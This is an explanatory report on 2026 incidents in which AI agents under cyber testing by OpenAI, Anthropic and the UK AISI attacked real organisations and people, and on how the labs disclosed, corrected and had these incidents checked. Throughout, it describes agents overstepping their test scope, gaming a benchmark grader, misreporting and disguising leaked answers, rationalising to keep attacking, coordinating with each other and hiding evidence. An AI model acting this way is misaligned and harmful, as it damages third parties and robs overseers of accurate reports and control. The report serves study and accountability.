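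5. Verify that the removal worked, and keep checking. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July. This could have looked like proof that the repair was sound, but agents reached the internet again about 35 hours later. OpenAI also reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Irregular has stated that no issues from its test environment remain active. For an affected website, a useful check would also confirm that the stolen credentials no longer work and that the site's data is correct.

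6. Tell everyone concerned how the clean-up ended. The first warning should have gone out much earlier, so this message can concentrate on what the tester and the hosts removed, what they could not reach and what the recipient still has to do. The developers who received files from AISI's agent, for example, need the file names and dates, because they may be the only people who can delete their copies.

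## What do the public reports reveal, withhold and later correct?

Before July 2026, a developer that caught its model misbehaving in a test usually described this in the system card, a long document on the model's abilities and conduct that is released with it. Anthropic did this in its April documents on Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that the model once ran an overly broad database query and accidentally saw answers it was not supposed to have. It submitted the leaked figure but widened its margin of error to avoid looking suspiciously precise. Anthropic did not observe this behavior in the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

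Two practices in the April documents would have suited the later incident reports. Anthropic's system card lists corrections near the front, including one to an outside research group's findings. In a separate risk update on the same model, Anthropic promised to show the redacted passages to its technical staff and some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

But a system card describes what a model tends to do, and its readers seldom have anything to repair. It also comes out at release, which can be too early. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before wider internal use, and the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The summer's incidents needed a different kind of document that listed dates, victims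 and what had gone wrong.

### The first statements

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had no common format to follow, so their first statements are hard to compare.

| Point | OpenAI, 21 July | Anthropic, 30 July | AISI, 4 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed "pre-release model" | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, out of seven models tested |
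| Outside parties | Hugging Face named, maker of the flawed package software unnamed | PyPI and Irregular named, three breached organisations unnamed | GitHub named, project and people unnamed |
| Counts | None | Three incidents in six of 141,006 runs | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Causes | Models "hyperfocused" on the test, and a previously unknown flaw | A misconfiguration, with no limits in the prompt on where to look | Persistence, hard and sometimes faulty tasks, open internet access, no purpose-built monitoring |
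| Harm | Test solutions taken from a production database | Credentials taken, several hundred rows reached, a malicious package run on 15 systems | Attempts on real people, but no resulting harm found |
| Transcripts | None promised | One promised within a week | Redacted excerpts in a technical report |
| Fixes promised | Stricter infrastructure controls, better monitoring and containment | More monitoring, better investigation tools, stricter checks on vendors | Narrower internet access, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |

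Anthropic and AISI count incidents differently. Anthropic counted four runs against one company as a single incident, while AISI counted each distinct action, so one run could add several to its total. AISI warned that its 19 cases were not separate incidents, but Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* described them as 19 attacks on real people and organisations. The cases included actions such as leaving a server exposed. Anthropic's agents did far more known damage, but a reader who compares Anthropic's three incidents with AISI's 19 actions could easily conclude that AISI's case was six times worse.

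AISI gave the most useful numbers because it reported how many runs each of the two models had. It also said the most about its own mistakes. OpenAI's statement came only a day after the company connected its agents to Hugging Face, so its lack of detail is less surprising.

OpenAI had also disclosed a separate model escape the day before. Axios reported that a pre-release model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, and that OpenAI had paused it.

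### How OpenAI's account grew

OpenAI added dated updates above its original text and left the old wording in place, so anyone can see what changed. On 28 July, it named Artifactory as the flawed software and reported the four accounts on four other services. It also explained that the "pre-release model", which had sounded like a product on its way to customers, was a research prototype it had never meant to sell.

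The larger changes came on 26 August. The July statement described models breaking out during one evaluation. The August account named Modal, traced the message board back to May, and acknowledged that staff had seen some of this before the break-in.

In July, OpenAI wrote that all the evidence pointed to models "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Its August findings make the motive look stranger, because most of the agents already had the correct flag, which they had got by cheating. They had read the benchmark's public paper and code and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had exploited the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's own grader did not check this, which meant that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days with no chance of raising their scores.

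Other agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is hard to reconcile with the "rather narrow testing goal" described in the July statement, but none of the dated updates revises that description.

OpenAI also found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This explanation is more useful than "hyperfocused" because testers can act on it by removing impossible tasks or giving agents an accepted way to stop. OpenAI probably could not have known this on 21 July.

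OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company shared updates along the way, including a talk at the Black Hat security conference, because others could learn from them. The updates were useful but scattered the record over several documents. In September, OpenAI began collecting such material on one page. The reference list of Järviniemi and colleagues describes three notices on that page, about Hugging Face, DSEwiki and the Ruby package registry RubyGems, along with nine reports of misaligned behaviour. It also includes a September NBC News story in which Google said its model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

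### Anthropic's reversal

Anthropic revised its judgement of the models much more openly. On 30 July it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. The harness is the software that surrounds the model and runs the test. Anthropic argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated.

The July post already contained some evidence against this. Before publishing its malicious package, Mythos 5 reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that issued the websites' security certificates and partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine.

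On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the July judgement and reported two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and attributed those claims to its wish to disclose quickly.

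The revision rests mainly on resampling experiments. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the stored transcript, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

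In another experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 each saw one result from the incident without the preceding history. They were much more likely than the original agent to recognise that the system was real, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it was not pursuing a task. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, but found only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state.

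Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. A clear statement of scope might therefore have protected the company from Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 needed more than that.

The September work also undermined the most encouraging claim in the July post. The internal research model had stopped once it realised that its target was real, and Anthropic had taken this as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. When researchers reran the transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic now says the model may have stopped by luck.

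Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports a similar claim from OpenAI, which said in its statement on the Irregular case that its model had believed a real website was part of the simulation. That may be true, but after Anthropic's reversal the claim needs more support than the model's own reasoning. AISI was more careful in August. According to Axios, it said it was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

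Some of the September reassurances cover less than they seem to. Anthropic reported that Claude had never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence of its actions. Anthropic states that this finding applies to the four incidents in the assessment and excludes AISI's. In AISI's test, the same Mythos 5 had left instructions for other agents and rewritten the visible history of its malicious code.

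The July page lists only one update, a 3 August correction to the name of the evaluation in OpenAI's incident. Someone who finds the page through a search engine can still read the withdrawn judgement without any warning. A line at the top linking to the September assessment would fix this.

### The October replays

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the attack on myNetwork. AISI (2026) described its analysis as a study of why the model had failed to respect its limits, separate from the repairs to the test environment. Both organisations replayed the incident from stored records but started at different points.

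Anthropic replayed the transcript from one decision point to see whether a model would begin the attack on myNetwork. Mythos 5 did so in 83% of replays and three other models in 0 to 13%, according to Kumari. Only one of Mythos 5's 43 original runs led to the attack, and the replays began after that run had already taken an unusual path, so the 83% is not the chance that a new test would end this way.

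AISI examined whether a model would continue. Järviniemi and colleagues started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. In long tasks, the software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary so that the model does not run out of space. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the situation was real. The model then either resumed the task for up to 50 turns or answered direct questions about the maintainer. Another AI simulated the replies from websites and tools, so no action reached a real person.

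Once about four edits were in place, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which implies a true rate of at least about 89% in that set-up, with 95% confidence. Adding an instruction not to attack stopped the attack in most runs, so a direct prohibition worked much better than facts about the victim.

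The other models did worse in AISI's replays than in Anthropic's. Six of the seven in AISI's main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The difference probably comes from the starting point, since a model that inherits a half-finished attack has more to abandon than one still deciding what to do. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) similarly concludes from the analyses that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks already under way almost never stopped.

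The gap between what the models say and what they do also depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

AISI also catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 pointed to a file in the repository with instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, the same mistake it had made in the PyPI incident. All the bad arguments favoured continuing the attack. Mythos 5 also gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. AISI calls this pattern "motivated reasoning", which is close to Anthropic's term, "biased reasoning".

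This is good evidence of a bias, but it doesn't show where the bias came from. AISI suspects that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task, but it had no access to the training data that could confirm this. Anthropic, which did have access, found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

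To find out whether the incident was a one-off, AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
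| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Some of the low rates are more reassuring than others. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it considered the attack harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if the attack were easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs, and AISI thinks its rate could have been higher in longer tests. GPT-6 Astra's high rate of 32% is weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

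The rates also vary widely between tests. In Anthropic's September replication of the PyPI scenario, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, against about 80% for Mythos 5. AISI measured 1% and 0.3% for the same two newer models. Anthropic's exercise had no solution within its stated scope, which may account for much of the difference. Both organisations rank Mythos 5 worst, and that ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

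Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer Claude models do better. Anthropic credits better training and has some direct evidence, because adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI points out that the newer models are also much better at noticing when their behaviour is being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave well elsewhere, and neither organisation has yet published an experiment that separates the two explanations. This matters to potential victims because a developer that credits training may see less need for outside controls.

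### Withheld names

Naming a victim can harm it. Other attackers may try to break into a company known to have a weak password before it fixes the problem, and customers may blame the company for an intrusion that a tester caused. Anthropic said it was promising only one transcript to protect the affected organisations. It promised that transcript, from the PyPI incident, within a week of 30 July. It was still announcing the release as new in its September assessment, so the transcript seems to have come out about five weeks late.

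Anonymity creates problems for others, though. Anthropic described the company hurt by the PyPI package as a security firm whose scanner routinely installs Python packages. Few companies fit that description, so readers started guessing, and StepSecurity, a software security company, had to say publicly that it was not the victim. If a description is that specific, the tester should check with the victim before publishing it or leave out the identifying details.

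AISI also made a mistake about who deserved the credit, which hardly anyone outside could have noticed while the names were withheld. It wrote in August that a human maintainer had caught the malicious code and refused it. Reuters later identified the project and Demir, the outsider who had spotted the code first.

Redaction works poorly for events on a public website, because someone can search for an exact sentence from a GitHub comment and find the page, the project and the people in it. This may be why Järviniemi and colleagues paraphrased some quotations as well as blacking out names. For their own investigation, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers from each side would see the full transcripts, while a larger group would work with redacted ones. METR's independent investigators are also due to receive the transcripts.

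Redaction limits what other readers can check. In 86% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited network records from the test range as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise. AISI judged this argument, among others, invalid, saying that the records showed only ordinary lookups of common services. That is plausible, but AISI blacked out parts of the records, so readers have to trust its description.

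Later reports also added some details that the first statements had left out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the eight other Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. XenoSpectrum, citing the assessment, reports that the model tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account and published a fake payment page to spread malware. In six of the runs, it repeatedly tried to guess the password of the evaluation computer. AISI had said in August that no agent had attacked its systems. Both accounts can be true if that computer was inside the sandbox, but AISI should clarify whether it was.

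In its audit of older tests, AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing close to four million messages by the time of its technical report in August, according to iTnews. This early count is of limited use until AISI also publishes what it found in the transcripts.

### Is the test to blame?

Some readers of these reports see little evidence that the models are dangerous, because the testers switched off the filters, asked the agents to hack, left internet access open and in some cases told the agents that everything was simulated. An agent that hacked something under those conditions arguably did what the test encouraged.

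AISI's own data partly supports this complaint. Some of its prompts wrongly told agents that the network they needed for the intended solution was off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that in seven of 10 Mythos 5 runs with this fault, the model tried to attack the forbidden network anyway. AISI also corrected the misleading words that the automatic summary had used for real people before running its replays, so the replays cannot show how much that wording contributed to the original attack.

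But AISI replies that agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task. The replays are stronger evidence against blaming the test design. In Anthropic's replays, all four models faced much the same situation, and Mythos 5 attacked far more often than the others. The test design made an attack possible, but it can't explain such a large difference between models. It is also a poor excuse for the seven runs with faulty prompts, because the agent couldn't have known that the prohibition was a mistake.

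Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, blames the testers for a more basic failure common to the incidents, telling Scientific American that nobody was monitoring the agents. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, defended AISI's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice" and said AISI was right to disclose it. The two views are compatible, since a sensible experiment can still lack monitoring.

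Anthropic has moved some way towards accepting responsibility on both sides. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had set out changes to its monitoring and test environments, and requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. In October, according to The Indian Express, the company said its internal systems would have flagged the myNetwork behaviour immediately, but that the model's conduct still mattered because the same failings could appear outside hacking tests.

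### The publicity charge

A more cynical reading is that the disclosures advertise the models. Constellation Research compared OpenAI and Anthropic to "dueling banjos", each answering the other with a cybersecurity disclosure, and headed an earlier piece on Anthropic's incidents with "Real worry or marketing?" Customers who read that a model broke into a well-known company do learn that the model is powerful.

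The first statements contained some self-promotion that critics could point to. OpenAI called the attack unprecedented, included a chart of recent models' hacking performance and encouraged defenders to apply for access to its models. It also quoted Hugging Face's chief executive praising its collaboration. Anthropic closed its July post with a list of differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, nearly all of which favoured Anthropic. AISI has nothing to sell, but it too used its statement to explain why an institute like it is needed.

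The reports include facts that are unflattering to the labs. Anthropic emphasised how basic its agents' techniques had been, which would not help it promote a model as an advanced hacker. The victims it contacted had noticed nothing, so it could have told them privately without publishing a report. It later withdrew the claims that had made its models look best. OpenAI had less choice about going public because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, but it didn't have to publish its staff's missed warnings in August.

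The criticism therefore applies more to how the reports are presented than to what they contain. Labs could address much of it by keeping product offers out of incident reports. OpenAI's invitation to apply for access did not help the people whose accounts its agents had entered, and on 21 July the statement did not yet mention those accounts.

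## Who checks the accounts that labs and institutes give?

Only Anthropic and Irregular had the transcripts behind Anthropic's July claim that its models had mistaken real companies for part of a simulation, so nobody else could test it. Anthropic deserves credit for withdrawing the claim, but it could just as easily have let it stand. Similarly, OpenAI and AISI each held most of the records of its own incident and decided what the public would learn about its conduct.

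Outsiders have since checked some of these accounts or agreed to do so.

| Check | Access | Funding | Right to publish | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 transcripts, the main message board, nine OpenAI researchers | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | Yes, after OpenAI's redactions | Report on 26 August |
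| CrowdStrike on OpenAI's findings | No public details | No public details | No public details | No separate report known |
| METR on Anthropic's four incidents | Transcripts, including from other periods, and employees | No fee from Anthropic | Yes, after narrow redactions, under the October terms | No report known |
| METR on AISI's incident | Transcripts promised | AISI is among METR's funders | No public details | No report known |
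| Hugging Face on its own intrusion | Its own logs and a recovered log of the agents' actions | Its own | Its own decision | First notice on 16 July, full report on 27 July |

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, produced the most thorough outside check. Their analysis is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July and began work at its offices that evening.

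OpenAI had planned for the investigation to last two days. After the investigators raised questions about their data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time. METR writes that it expanded and revised the report significantly as a result. The investigation would therefore have been much weaker without the extra time, which the investigators had no right to.

OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had cooperated or hidden anything. OpenAI requested the question of whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour, which was worth asking but was also the most likely of the seven to shift blame away from the models.

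The agreement did not cover the events of May, the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the extent of the security compromise, how well OpenAI had investigated, or what it planned to repair. METR did not examine whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, so readers can't learn from its report whether OpenAI found every affected party or warned them in time.

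The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it down. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for the access such work should have, including running the models involved and analysing their training data. METR had published the proposal the day before it signed with OpenAI, but it received neither kind of access.

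OpenAI paid no fee, in line with METR's policy, but gave the investigators free use of GPT-5.6 Sol worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations. It also removed some context about how the research model had been trained and used. This omission matters because the training may explain why the agents cooperated so readily. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from those it points out in the text.

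METR also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that some of its judgement calls were affected by its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. An investigator that depends on such invitations has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody pays it.

One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents without waiting for the company to ask. That comparison seems right for the scope of the work. However, OpenAI did go beyond its original offer, and METR praises OpenAI's staff for being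 forthcoming.

### Where the findings differ

METR's findings conflict most clearly with OpenAI's first statement, which described models trying to get test solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate their flags. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, although they realised that it was out of scope and unethical.

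OpenAI's August report matches METR's findings about the scorer, but it drew on METR's work, so the match is weaker evidence than the same result from two separate investigations. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims.

OpenAI and METR also give different figures for the faulty tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of ExploitGym, while METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that about 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Both figures could be right if models had earlier passed some of the impossible tasks by cheating. In that case, OpenAI's earlier scores on the benchmark would have been too high.

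CrowdStrike, a security company, could in principle have covered the parts that METR's terms left out. OpenAI engaged it as an adviser to "validate key findings" and to help identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. This work may well have improved OpenAI's report, but OpenAI does not appear to have published CrowdStrike's conclusions separately, so readers can't tell whether CrowdStrike confirmed, for example, the list of affected parties or only the technical route of the attack.

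Outsiders have tested OpenAI's repairs at least once. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour and had found several new vulnerabilities. The monitoring might still have caught the July attack, as OpenAI says, but the test gives reason to doubt that it would catch more careful agents.

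### The reviews of Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic gave METR better terms than OpenAI had. Their agreement, which Anthropic announced on 9 September, covers all four of Anthropic's incidents. It initially runs for eight weeks, but the two can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should help it judge whether the incidents are part of a wider pattern. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.

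Anthropic found incident D while preparing for this review. METR does not seem to have published its findings yet. If the eight weeks began on 9 September, they ended on 4 November.

In late November, METR's list of updates included two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report but nothing on the four incidents or on AISI. The list is incomplete, since it also omits the Hugging Face report, but no report on either case seems to have appeared elsewhere by early December. Anthropic is therefore still the only source for its revised explanation of its models' behaviour.

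In August, AISI wrote that it intended to work with METR on an independent review and that the two were still settling its scope. AISI and Anthropic have since each analysed the attack on myNetwork, but both have a stake in the result, because AISI looks better if the model was at fault and Anthropic looks better if the test was.

METR has a possible conflict of interest with AISI that it doesn't have with the labs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies but that its donors include AISI. AISI's grant may be small beside the commitments of about $71 million that METR raised in the six months to August. METR could address most of the concern by stating the grant's amount in its report.

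### Evidence from outside the lab

Hugging Face had its own evidence, so it could investigate without OpenAI's permission, and it decided for itself what to publish. When it published its 16 July notice, it did not yet know whose agents were responsible, so it could not have softened the notice to protect a relationship with OpenAI.

The two sets of records match on at least one important date. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruder on 13 July, and METR found that OpenAI's transcripts supported this. This is stronger confirmation than if METR and OpenAI had only agreed on what the transcripts showed, because Hugging Face's logs came from different machines under different control.

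A victim's records have limits too. Hugging Face could see that agents had opened five datasets connected with hacking benchmarks, but the agents could have been looking for either answers or clues about the scorer. Investigators needed the agents' reasoning to tell which. Hugging Face also could not see what the agents did inside OpenAI.

Like any company after a breach, Hugging Face has its own interests. OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face and contributed to its fuller report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about working as an evaluator. These interests and ties don't make Hugging Face's account unreliable, but they are a reason to give the 16 July notice particular weight.

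Outsiders can sometimes check a lab's account from public traces. In *Edition 14* (2026), the journalist Hakan describes how someone called Boyd correctly identified the package from Anthropic's incident A as "mlflow-ui". Boyd announced this on a Discord server on 6 September and seems to have worked it out about a month earlier.

Hakan reported in the newspaper Der Standard that a man from Vienna had stopped the malicious software, while Anthropic had credited PyPI's automatic defences with removing it. Both could be true if, for instance, a person's report and an automatic system each played a part. PyPI's own records could settle this without Anthropic's help.

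This kind of check works only where an agent has left public evidence. An outsider would need the transcript or the affected company's logs to confirm how many users' records an agent read in incident B.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In October and November, both labs began letting outside evaluators work on their premises before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving METR staff employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, the six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

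METR still cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. If Anthropic's lawyers had advised the company after an incident on when to warn a victim, METR could compare the date Anthropic discovered the incident with the date it warned the victim, but probably could not read the advice.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic. It draws mainly on excerpts that thezvi collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

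| Evaluator | What it examines | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Staff encouraged to cooperate | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, over four months | Pre-approved staff; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
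| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not specified | Redactions, which METR can disclose |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Selected researchers | Nothing public about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Some findings, though its reports are mainly for OpenAI |

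Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the access assessors have falls well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team.

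OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. The projects could still produce good research, but according to thezvi, none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and METR had asked to study internal incidents.

The two labs' written powers over redaction look similar. Neither can remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and evaluators can generally tell readers when a redaction matters. OpenAI has an extra power under its agreement with Apollo, which can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

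OpenAI can also request publication delays, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Reuters mentions redactions but not delays in its account of Anthropic's terms. A delay of a few weeks does little harm to a study of training methods, but it would matter a great deal if an assessor had found an affected company that nobody had warned. The assessor would need to get a warning to that company immediately, without waiting to publish its report.

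Even narrow redactions can remove most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of the new terms, though it did not concern the summer's incidents. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative because it could have helped competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this to readers.

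Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of independence, because an evaluator with little access may have nothing that the lab wants to remove.

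The labs' concern about secrets is reasonable, but *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, another Reuters story, carried by The Indian Express, reports that both went further and were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The story cites two people familiar with the talks, and both companies dispute parts of the account. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

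Money is a further problem for evaluators not funded by donations. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't depend financially on the company it evaluates. Yet Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and expects each company to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic is right, and until such funding exists, Accenture's favourable findings will deserve more scepticism than METR's.

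### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside investigator also depends on employees who will tell it where to look. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi.

The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job.

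These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have approved the collaboration with METR and still objected to particular messages, and a company can legitimately limit what its staff share even with a trusted investigator. But a policy can be so vague that almost any useful conversation breaks it. Outsiders would need to see the policy and the messages to decide which happened here.

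OpenAI's communications about the dismissals could discourage other employees from disagreeing openly about safety, whoever was right. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared this had happened. Balesni has also said that, in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more.

Clear written permission would help employees speak to outside reviewers. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows employees to share confidential information, so those who do can cite it. At OpenAI, an employee who is not on the approved list can contact Apollo, but Apollo has to involve the company before the two can discuss anything of substance. If that employee thought OpenAI had warned a victim too late, they could not tell Apollo why without OpenAI finding out first.

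## What does the law require them to report?

Unlike access for outside reviewers, a legal duty to report does not depend on the lab's permission. Few such duties clearly covered the incidents of 2026. California's frontier AI law did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, according to the state agency that receives such reports. The EU's AI Act probably covers more of the incidents. Data-breach law is stricter than either, but it puts most of the work on the company the agent broke into.

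| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Duty: 2 August 2025. Enforcement: 2 August 2026 |
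| EU and UK GDPR | The organisation that controls the personal data | The data protection regulator, and the people concerned if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the regulator | EU: May 2018. UK version: 2021 |

None of the three AI laws requires a developer to tell the victim anything.

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

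- Somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

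If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

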